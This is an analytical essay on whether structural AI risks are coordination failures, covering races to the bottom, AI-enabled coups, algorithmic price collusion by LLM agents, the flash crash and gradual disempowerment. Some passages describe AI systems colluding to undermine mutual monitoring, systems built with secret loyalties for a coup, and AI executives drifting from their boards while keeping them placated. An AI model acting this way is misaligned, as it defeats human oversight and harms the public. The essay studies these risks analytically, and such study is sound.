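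They also point to older races to the bottom in meatpacking, mining and steamboats, which happened because companies could pass the costs of poor safety on to others and stopped once regulation made the companies pay. This explains the races mainly by bad incentives, and at most secondarily by failed coordination. Their analysis leaves out military AI, so it provides little reassurance about autonomous weapons. It suggests that competition will reward AI developers more reliably for preventing visible failures, such as a chatbot insulting customers, than for preventing a biological attack whose planners used several models and left no record of which one helped.

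The joint-actor test gives an awkward result where competition does reward safety. Companies that compete by adding costly precautions might all earn more if they agreed to stop, like the labs in Game 3 that would rather keep silent about their flaws. Perfect coordination among these companies would then lower safety standards.

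## Harm from actors who coordinate well

If companies would earn more by jointly dropping their precautions, coordination would cause the harm instead of removing it, which is a problem for the reduction claim. But a harm refutes the claim outright only if it is structural and the actors as a group do not want to remove it. Several of the best-known examples clearly meet the second condition but not the first.

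### Diffuse responsibility and willful indifference

Critch and Russell sort large-scale harms from AI with a decision tree. The first question is whether a unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, is primarily accountable for the technology.

| Question | Answer that settles the type | Type of harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group primarily accountable? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Rival firms' trading algorithms crash a market |
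| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected | Half of young adults come to rely on one advice chatbot |
| Did they expect a substantial risk? | No | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant teaches people to distrust one another |
| Did they intend harm? | No | 4. Willful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system that hurts its users |
| Were they acting for a state? | No | 5. Criminal weaponization | A criminal loads a delivery drone with explosives |
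| Were they acting for a state? | Yes | 6. State weaponization | An army uses drones for mass killing |

The method comes from safety engineers, who use such trees to make sure their list covers every possible failure. Critch and Russell admit that a complete list can still be useless, such as one that sorts every harm by whether it happened on a prime-numbered day of the month.

In one of the Type 1 stories in "TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI", scientists release an algorithm that predicts facts about people from public and purchasable data. Employers use it to screen out applicants who are likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and more of them turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and those arrests become training data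 for the algorithm. A single employer who ignored the predictions would hardly slow the cycle.

Critch and Russell compare Type 1 to a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource that they all want to keep. But the screening example may not fit this comparison. Suppose screening saves the employers 10 in total, and the extra crime costs them 3 and everyone else 20. Employers who decided together would keep screening, because they would still gain 7. So the joint-actor test can point to bad incentives even where responsibility is diffuse.

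In the Type 4 story, a company called X-corp runs automated A/B tests, which try different versions of a product on different users and keep whichever does best. The system finds that it can attract more users by getting existing users to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but changing a profitable strategy never seems convenient. One employee gets an outside nonprofit to audit the company. The auditors can't understand the testing system, which no law requires X-corp to make intelligible, and they find no fault. X-corp continues to grow and to harm its users.

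Nobody in this case fails to coordinate with a rival. Yet if X-corp counts as one actor, it could end the harm by itself, so the harm isn't structural and the reduction claim still holds. That conclusion changes if the actors are instead the people inside X-corp. One of them acted differently by arranging the audit, but nothing changed. A manager who objected would probably be replaced by one who didn't, and the managers and shareholders as a group like things as they are.

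The result also changes if there are five such companies, each with its own users. Four-fifths of the harm remains if one company reforms, and all of it remains if the five merge. This is a structural risk even if the companies don't compete with one another.

Critch and Russell's remedies for Type 4 don't depend on companies agreeing with each other. They want society to continually examine technology companies for their effects on people, as it does food and drug companies. They also want AI systems that auditors can understand, so that indifferent creators have fewer chances to "look the other way".

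### Developers who deploy anyway

Three years earlier, Critch and Krueger had started from a similar question about a narrower set of events, the deployment of AI that humanity could neither stop nor survive. If no single team was mainly responsible for the technology, they called the event uncoordinated. If one team was responsible, it might have failed to see how powerful its system was, failed to see that the system was misaligned, or lost control of the release. The remaining category is voluntary deployment, where the developers let it happen. Critch and Krueger suggest three reasons why they might:

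- **Indifference:** they pursue some other goal and don't care whether humanity survives.
- **Malice:** an army or a terrorist group hopes to control the system and threaten its enemies with it.
- **Confusion:** developers who would normally care about human welfare are won over by bad moral arguments, which might even come from an AI system.

A confused, indifferent or malicious team could cause harm even if most AI researchers had made alignment easy and had secured the powerful systems that already existed. Better information might be enough to stop a confused team, but an indifferent or malicious team already understands what it is doing.

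If a single team could hold back a dangerous AI system but deploys it anyway, the risk is not structural. It can be structural when many teams are able to deploy one. Suppose a hundred indifferent groups each have an independent 1% chance of deploying such a system in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. If one group decides not to deploy, the chance falls only to 63.0%. The risk is structural by the usual counterfactual test, because a change in one group's behavior barely reduces it. Yet the groups are not failing to reach an agreement, since none of them wants one.

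### Joint campaigns against regulation

Rival companies sometimes coordinate well against the public. In December 1953, after researchers had linked smoking to cancer, the heads of the largest US tobacco companies met in New York and planned a joint campaign to cast doubt on the evidence. From 1989, the Global Climate Coalition, which included major oil companies, opposed binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions. BP left in the late 1990s, but the coalition continued for several years. Critch and Russell cite both industries as precedents and warn that an AI industry could interfere with regulation in the same way, possibly much faster.

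Political spending of this kind solves a coordination problem among companies. Suppose a safety law would cost each of five companies $30 million, and a $60 million campaign would block it. No company would pay for the campaign alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay. If they agree to pay $12 million each, every company comes out $18 million ahead. If the law would have been worth $500 million to the public, the companies' cooperation leaves the public worse off, as in Game 3.

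The AI industry began to pool political money in August 2025 with Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on US elections. The launch announcement, reprinted as Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), called it the industry's first comprehensive, bipartisan effort "to organize political support". It had more than $100 million in commitments. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm gave a combined $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections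 through two committees of its own.

The donors don't describe this as a campaign to shift costs onto the public. In *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), the network's leaders say they are up against people who want to slow AI down, deny American workers its benefits and create a patchwork of regulation. In the same article, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs warns that bad policy could cost the United States its economic strength and national security. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, Brockman donated to support the few politicians who back AI even though it is unpopular, and considered the mission bigger than any company. He had also written in 2025 that being in favor of AI did not mean being against regulation.

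Whether the campaign does harm depends on the merits of each law it opposes. If the donors are right about those laws, the campaign helps outsiders and is not an example of harm from actors who coordinate well. The joint-actor test shows only that better coordination would not lead the donors to drop the campaign.

The industry was also divided. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules, and its backers include Anthropic, which gave at least $40 million to an affiliated group. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections and Public First spent more than $63 million. In *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) cites a tracker that counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 congressional seats.

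Much of that money went to one primary in New York. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. Both networks might have preferred that neither spend anything, so part of this spending was probably a coordination failure between them. An agreement to stay out would have saved them about $23 million, but it would not have changed how safe any AI system is.

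It is hard to say what the spending achieved. Forty-one of the 48 candidates whom Leading the Future backed won, but many of them were in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most they spent on any such race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

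A campaign against regulation can lose many races and still succeed, because it is much easier to stop or dilute a law than to pass one, as NDTV Profit points out. A federal law has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, and most laws need 60 votes in the Senate. The campaign also looks structural, in that it doesn't seem to depend on any one donor. Brockman backed out of giving a second $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, and Ron Conway, another prominent donor, said he would not give again, but Leading the Future still finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

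### Algorithms that keep prices high

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three ways groups of AI systems can fail. In miscoordination, the systems want the same thing but fail to cooperate. In conflict, they have different goals and don't cooperate. In collusion, they cooperate when people would rather they didn't. Collusion matters for safety as well as for markets, because any scheme in which one AI system checks another depends on the two not helping each other deceive people.

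The best evidence on collusion comes from experiments with prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms. Each copy could see its own sales and profits and both firms' prices for up to the last 100 rounds, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the other firm was also using AI. The copies could communicate only through their prices.

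Fish and colleagues ran the market for 300 rounds, 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices ended up above the competitive level with both. In one prompt, they noted that a lower price usually sells more. In the other, they repeated the importance of profit instead, which led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. When they replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent charged more, so worries about price wars seem to be part of the cause. They found similar results with the newer GPT-5.2.

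We can calculate from their demand formula who would gain and lose from perfect collusion. If both firms charge the competitive price of $1.47, they earn about $44.6 a round between them, and customers get $71.5 more in value than they pay. At the monopoly price of $1.93, the firms earn $67.5 and the customers' surplus falls to $32.7. Collusion earns the firms an extra $22.9 a round but costs customers $38.8, leaving the two groups $15.9 worse off overall.

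In the notation of the joint-actor test, E is competition and J is the monopoly price. The social optimum, S, is a price equal to the $1 production cost, where total welfare is $117.6. The loss under competition is W(S) − W(E) = 117.6 − 116.1 = 1.5, the sum of 17.4 from bad incentives and −15.9 from failed coordination. As in Game 3, the firms' failure to act together protects outsiders, here the customers.

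Other experiments suggest that collusion between AI agents is fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) put agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 into a similar market. They made some agents patient, by telling them to maximize long-term profit, and others impatient.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
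| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion mostly weakened when the agents differed or when there were more than three. The exception was a difference in model size, where the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues cite a study from outside the laboratory in which pricing algorithms raised profit margins only when all local competitors had adopted them.

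High prices are not always a sign of collusion. In a real cartel, a firm that cuts its price can expect the others to punish it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for this by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price, and comparing its rival's behavior with and without the cut. Of nine language models prompted to set prices without further training, only one punished the cut. The others mostly followed fixed rules that did not depend on the market. Tran and Yu also trained a small model in two ways. Both versions learned to charge about the monopoly price and earned the same profits when paired with their own copies. Only one version learned to respond to a rival's price cut, and it did so in only four of nine training runs.

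In either case, customers pay the same and the firms as a group are happy with the result, so the joint-actor test points to bad incentives. But the remedy depends on whether anyone is enforcing the high price. If nobody is, a firm that notices can undercut its rival and keep the customers, but if somebody is, the authorities may have to step in.

It is doubtful whether a cartel of two firms is a structural risk, because one firm could make a large difference on its own. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) includes a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna in which three of five markets settled into collusion. When both firms kept their agents, prices stayed in the collusive range for all of the next 30 market rounds. When one firm switched to a fresh agent, prices stayed in that range for only 9 of 30 rounds. The switch did not benefit customers, however, since the new agents started out charging even more than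 a monopolist would.

The case for calling the risk structural is stronger across a whole economy. If firms in thousands of markets hand their pricing to similar models because doing so is profitable, one firm's refusal changes only its own market. The firms would have no reason to agree to stop.

### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

A small group that seized control of a country with the help of AI would be an extreme case of good coordination. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that would-be dictators have always needed many people's help, and that AI could remove that need. They describe three ways a coup might happen. A head of state or a company could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others then deploy. Or a few people at an AI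 company could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a coup.

The difficulty of coordinating many people currently protects against coups. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 95% chance of going through with it. The chance that all of them do is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI does the work of 95 of them and never refuses, the chance that the other five all go through with it is 77%. In the multiplicity taxonomy, this is one stakeholder delegating to many AI systems, so the danger grows as the number of stakeholders falls.

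A particular coup, like a single malicious deployment, would be misuse in the older terminology, because the plotters could call it off. The opportunity for a coup is structural, because once AI can do the work of an army and a civil service, stopping one group leaves the same opportunity for the next. Merging AI projects, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend as a way to end a race, might make this danger worse by leaving fewer people who could refuse to take part.

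### A bargain that includes the victims

A defender of the reduction claim can reply that all of these cases are coordination failures, and that the mistake was to leave the victims out of the group. This reply draws on *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) by the economist Ronald Coase. If bargaining is free and everyone's rights are clear, the people affected by a harm can always strike a deal that produces the greatest total value. For example, neighbors who lose 30 from a factory's smoke can pay the factory 20 to stop if it has the right to pollute and gains only 10 from doing so. If the neighbors have a right to clean air instead, the factory would have to pay them at least 30 to continue, so it stops anyway.

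The same reasoning applies to the two developers from the earlier example, who would deploy a system together at any risk up to 33%. At a risk of 20%, they expect to gain 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. Society would lose 9,900 in a disaster, of which outsiders would bear 9,700, so outsiders expect to lose 0.2 × 9,700 = 1,940. If the outsiders paid the developers 50 to wait, everybody would be better off. Nobody makes this deal, so it is a coordination failure in which they all miss an outcome they would prefer.

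Critch and Russell suggest analyzing an AI system meant to benefit society as a game with at least four players: the system, its creators, its users, and the rest of society as one or more players. If the rest of society is a player, it seems arbitrary to leave it out of the group whose coordination is in question, so including it is more than a trick with definitions.

Bargaining is expensive, and much of Coase's article is about what happens as a result. Suppose each unit in the developers' example is worth $1 million, and the outsiders are 194 million people who each expect to lose $10. A payment of 25 cents from each would raise $48.5 million, more than enough to compensate the developers for the $40 million they give up. But someone has to find these people, explain the danger, get their agreement and collect the money. If that costs more than about $9.80 a person, the bargain costs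 more than it saves.

**Each victim has little reason to take part.** In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. If five companies shared the $40 million, each would have $8 million to defend and could easily afford a lobbyist. Each outsider has only $10 at stake and benefits from a deal whether or not they contribute, so many of them will leave the work to others. This is a serious coordination failure in the ordinary sense, but it is among the victims, and better agreements between AI companies would not fix it.

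The midterm elections show that scattered people can sometimes win. Two-thirds of voters told an exit poll that AI would do more harm than good, and Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Voting takes little effort, and people can see a data center being built near their homes, but they can't see a 20% risk in an unreleased system. Where voters won, they did so by outvoting the industry rather than by bargaining with it or paying the builders to leave.

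**Some people have nothing to offer.** In a bargain, people's losses count only as far as they can pay to prevent them, so someone with no money has no influence however much they suffer. Critch and Krueger describe a future in which machines have displaced people from the economy so thoroughly that most of them have "no power to bid" for humanity's survival. Even those who can pay may not like the terms. In the pricing experiment, customers could gain by paying the two firms $30 a round not to collude, but they would keep only $41.50 of value, compared with $71.50 under an effective ban. Such payments would also encourage other firms to threaten harm in order to be paid to stop.

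**The strong can break their promises.** Coase's bargains need someone to enforce them, and people who plot a coup are trying to take control of the enforcer. Suppose citizens offered a group of plotters a fortune to abandon a coup. If the plotters took the money and seized power anyway, no court could make them pay it back. If they disarmed first, the citizens could refuse to pay. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Daron Acemoglu, 2003) makes this argument about politics in general.

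People can agree to bad deals. X-corp's users in effect made a deal with the company when they chose to use its products. They don't know that the products create the problems they solve, and the auditors couldn't find out either. Critch and Russell compare some agreements to bets, which look good to both sides even though only one side can be right. A mediator who looks only for terms that both parties will accept may therefore choose terms that are terrible for the less informed party.

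Future people cannot bargain. Someone alive today could represent them, and a government could even borrow money to protect them and leave them to repay it. But they can't choose their representative, check what was agreed or withdraw if the terms are bad, and if the harm is extinction, they will never exist to object. Critch and Krueger note that safety from extinction concerns future stakeholders as well as present ones, and quote a warning that risk assessments rarely value the existence of future generations.

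### Whether the enlarged claim still distinguishes anything

The claim would hold whatever happens if a defender enlarged it to treat all these obstacles merely as reasons why coordination fails. If the group includes everyone whose welfare counts, the outcome they would choose together, J, is by definition the social optimum, S. W(S) − W(J) is therefore always zero, and any loss counts entirely as failed coordination. Game 2, where both labs prefer the race, would get the same diagnosis as Game 1, where both want to escape it.

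The enlarged claim is also far too broad. A landowner who poisons a river, a lone X-corp and an ordinary burglar all cause losses that a free and perfectly enforced bargain could prevent. These harms aren't structural, because in each case one actor could prevent the harm by stopping. So even if every harmful structural risk is a coordination failure in this sense, not every coordination failure is a structural risk, and half of the reduction claim fails.

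A more modest version can still be false. It counts a harm as a coordination failure only if a bargain would be worth making after everyone has paid for the bargaining. The developers' example is then a coordination failure if bargaining costs $5 a person, but not if it costs $15. This version is useful in practice because it identifies the harms that cheaper bargaining could prevent, for instance through class-action lawsuits or consumer associations. AI might also reduce these costs if people had trustworthy assistants that could negotiate for millions of them at once. This version would still exclude the coup and most harms to future generations, where the obstacle isn't the cost of negotiating.

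The modest version also distinguishes an agreement that developers want from a law that somebody has to impose on them, while the enlarged claim treats these two remedies as one. Developers who profit from a harm will probably spend money opposing such a law, and the better they coordinate, the more they can spend.

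## Structural harm where no agreement has failed

Cartels and lobbying campaigns do harm because their members agree. Other harms involve neither an agreement nor a failure to reach one that everyone wanted. The people involved may not have foreseen the harm, or those who could prevent it may gain from it. A new technology can also make waiting dangerous, or people can lose control of a process while it is still making them richer.

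### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Critch and Russell put the temporary loss at more than $1 trillion.

The CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and securities, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. Offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by 55% since the morning. Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company, then set out to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

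| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | Waddell & Reed's program starts selling. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, take many of the first contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | These traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up. The E-Mini falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
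| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price soon begins to recover. |
| From about 2:45 | Many firms' systems stop trading individual shares. Some shares sell for a penny and others for $100,000. |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are back to normal. |

High trading volume usually suggests plenty of buyers, but here the high-frequency traders were largely passing the same contracts back and forth. If they traded an extra 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell an extra 900 in the next, although nobody new wanted to buy. The extreme share prices came from "stub quotes", which dealers post far from the market price only because they must quote a price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

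FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that Waddell & Reed said its contracts were only 1% of the day's volume and that the market normally absorbed such trades easily. But much of that volume came from traders reselling contracts to one another. Up to 2:45, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts, and investors who wanted to increase theirs bought about 50,000. The company's program accounted for 35,000 of the sales. Without it, sales would have been about 45,000, which the buyers could have absorbed, though this is a rough estimate because falling prices probably attracted some of the buyers. In a similar earlier sale, the company used manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

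One company could therefore probably have prevented this crash by selling more slowly, which makes the crash a poor example of structural risk. The market's fragility is a better one. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May as they had on the three days before. Another hasty sale on a nervous day might have had the same effect. The crash also involved some misuse. In 2015 US prosecutors accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to it with fake sell orders, and Sarao later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

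If a single company had owned every trading program in the market, it would have known about the large sale in advance. The burst of trading at 2:45 would not have happened, because the company would have gained nothing by selling contracts to itself. But it would still have needed outside investors to take the contracts on a bad day, and it could still have chosen a program that ignored the price. In August 2012, faulty software at one firm, Knight Capital, sent out many unintended orders that cost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

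A single owner's main advantage would have been combining what separate firms already knew. Sharing information is part of coordination, so the reduction claim explains some of the crash, but it doesn't explain ignorance that everyone shares. If nobody has worked out how the programs will interact, firms can trust one another completely, exchange everything they know and still crash the market. Once regulators understood the danger, the SEC quickly announced a remedy, automatic trading pauses for every stock in the S&P 500.

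### Jobs, monopoly and privacy

People who foresee a harm may still let it happen if it falls on somebody else. Job loss is the simplest of the economic examples that Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention. Suppose ten firms each employ 100 call-centre workers at $40,000 a year, and AI can do each worker's job for $10,000. Each firm saves $3 million a year by switching. A firm that keeps its staff can't protect the other 900 workers, and may lose so many customers to cheaper rivals that it can't protect its own. If the ten firms decided together, they would still switch, and save $30 million a year.

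The firms might make a different joint decision if the layoffs hurt their own sales. Suppose the workers find no new jobs, so they lose $4 million in pay for each firm that switches, and suppose they would have spent all of it at these ten firms. The firms would lose only the profit on those sales. Since each firm saves $3 million by switching, they would regret switching together only if profit made up more than 75% of the price, and few firms have margins close to that.

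If the workers instead find new jobs at $25,000, they lose a total of $15 million a year while the firms gain $30 million. Total welfare rises if a dollar counts the same for everyone, so the joint-actor test shows no loss. The workers are still worse off unless somebody compensates them. Because the test adds up gains and losses, it can miss harm that comes from how they are distributed.

AI could also encourage monopoly by giving large firms lower costs per user. Suppose an AI system costs $900 million a year to develop and $1 a year per user to run. A company with 100 million users needs to charge each of them $10 a year to cover its costs, while a company with 900 million needs to charge only $2. The larger company can profitably charge $3, a price at which its rival would lose $7 per user. If the leader decided not to grow, another company could take its place, so the danger doesn't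 depend much on any one company. But a monopolist has no competitors left to coordinate with and is satisfied with the result.

The loss of privacy is a more mixed case. Companies that sell personal data would gain nothing by agreeing to stop, but their users may have a coordination problem, because one person's data help companies predict what similar people will do. Suppose 1,000 people can each get $5 for sharing their data, and each person's data cost the others $20 in total, for example through higher insurance prices. Each person gains by sharing, but if they all share, each gains $5 and loses about $20, so they would all prefer that nobody shared. The reduction claim is right about these users, and an association that bargained for them could help.

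### Reasons to strike first

A country's nuclear weapons deter an attack if enough of them would survive it to strike back. Submarines and mobile missiles are likely to survive mainly because they are hard to find. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a concern that AI could help a state find them by collecting and analysing far more data. In a crisis, a government that feared losing its missiles would have a reason to escalate first, and its enemy would have a reason to act even sooner. This could happen without either side wanting a war, and the fighting might not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is, but a government might act on the fear even if its missiles were safe.

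Computer networks create a similar problem, known as the cybersecurity dilemma. Breaking into an enemy's networks is a good way to learn about its plans, but the enemy can't easily tell this from preparation for an attack. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, both sides have more reason to break in early.

Better AI need not always favour attackers, however. Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender have equally good tools, each of which finds any given flaw with probability p. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the attacker can expect to find 100p(1 − p) unfixed flaws. That is 9 when p is 10%, 25 when it is 50%, and 9 again when it is 90%. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern, in which progress first helps attackers and then defenders, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). But if the defender fixes only half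 of the flaws it finds, an attacker can expect to find about 50 unfixed flaws when p is 90%.

The best case for the reduction claim comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which treats war as failed bargaining. War is costly for both sides, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost them a and b respectively. A should accept any share of the territory above p − a, and B should let A have any share below p + b. Because both costs are positive, some division always suits both. States may still fail to agree on one because they bluff about their strength or resolve, can't trust each other's promises, or, less often in Fearon's view, are fighting over something they can't divide.

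An advantage to striking first makes promises hard to trust. Let A's chance of winning be f if A attacks first and s if B does. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least f − a, and B only if A's share is at most s + b. A division that satisfies both exists only if

f − s ≤ a + b.

Suppose war costs each state 0.15. If f is 0.55 and s is 0.45, any share for A between 0.40 and 0.60 keeps the peace. If AI then makes surprise attacks more effective, raising f to 0.70 and lowering s to 0.30, A needs at least 0.55 and B will allow at most 0.45. No division then keeps the peace, although the two states together would still get 1 from peace and only 0.70 from war.

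Two states that could enforce any promise would never fight this war, so it is a coordination failure under the joint-actor test. An agreement would protect neutral countries too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as an encouraging precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which helped each side keep its ability to retaliate. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

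The bargaining account does not cover all of the danger. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders benefit and other people suffer. If the leaders on both sides gain from a war, they have not missed a deal they wanted. A war that starts because software mistakes a flock of birds for missiles is closer to the flash crash than to a failed negotiation. The account also takes the available weapons as given. A company that builds better ocean sensors for fishing fleets might expose submarines without anyone breaking an agreement or failing to reach one.

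A successful bargain can also do harm. Suppose only A learns to find its enemy's submarines, and its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8 whoever attacks first. With the same costs as before, the peaceful range for A's share moves from 0.35–0.65 to 0.65–0.95. B can avoid war by giving up territory, but the people who live there may lose their freedom.

### The production web

Competition can also take control away from everyone who takes part in it. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in which companies buy software to do their managers' work. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until mines, builders, power suppliers and robot factories form a "production web" that needs nothing from people. At first people get cheap goods and generous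 retirement packages. By the time people are sure the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies go on to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result no matter who carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away. In the production web, the process is robust because competitors keep replacing whoever slows down.

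Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, replied that the story was really about misaligned AI. He argued that a company whose AI served its shareholders would also automate and trade with machines, but would use the proceeds to give the shareholders what they wanted, including food and air. Competition would not prevent this, he thought, because looking after people costs little. If the average investor saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, Christiano estimated that your share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his point.

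Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In Critch's version, boards of directors at first meet regularly with their AI chief executives to correct them. The meetings slow the company down, so the boards hold fewer of them, and each AI drifts further from what its board wants. Critch described this as a failure to bargain, since every board wishes the others would stop cutting back on meetings. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

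Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, sided with Christiano in the discussion. He expected governments to act if AI advisers were honest enough to warn them that everyone was about to die. A handful of powers dominate the AI industry, few enough to bargain, and they could withstand a slowdown. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century.

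Critch and Christiano disagreed less about the causes than about what researchers should work on. Critch wrote that the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, which takes skill at both cooperation and alignment. Better alignment methods would make it easier for a company to stay in control of its AI, and an agreement would stop its rivals from gaining by giving up control of theirs. Enough progress on either might prevent the disaster.

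Whether the production web is a coordination failure depends on whether the boards would prefer to slow down together. Critch believes they would, but a board could want its rivals to stop without wanting a joint slowdown. In Game 2, each lab would like the other to be careful, yet both prefer the race to a joint slowdown. In Critch and Russell's later version of the story, automation at first improves the average quality of life in almost every country, so the boards have little reason to want a slowdown while people still have the power to stop. By the time people want to stop, they may no longer have that power. Even a successful shutdown would then bring decades of hardship, and an unsuccessful one could mean war with the automated companies.

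### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues (2025) extend this argument from companies to governments and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. In the United States, workers' pay makes up about 60% of the economy and consumer spending about 70%. Even a harmful ideology has needed living followers, so it tended to die out if it ruined them. If AI systems do the work, staff the army and spread the ideas, all these limits weaken, even if every system follows its instructions.

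Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", whose governments get their revenue from oil or other resources instead of taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison is only suggestive. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, although it already had strong institutions and still needed its people to work and fight.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice what was happening and stop it, because companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes further automation easier. Remedies can backfire too. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, people keep an income but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. In the milder outcome, people are richer than ever but control very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses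 outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account treats people as onlookers while technology drives history. All the feedback in the account makes matters worse, and none of it comes from people resisting. Jedlička expects conflict between those who earn a living from AI and those it excludes. Precedents include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who used collective bargaining to contest AI in 2023. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could each slow or redirect automation.

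These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or the same everywhere, but they are weaker evidence that people would keep their influence. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make police and armies better at stopping unrest. Countries that kept people in charge might preserve an alternative, but they would face pressure to keep up with countries that didn't.

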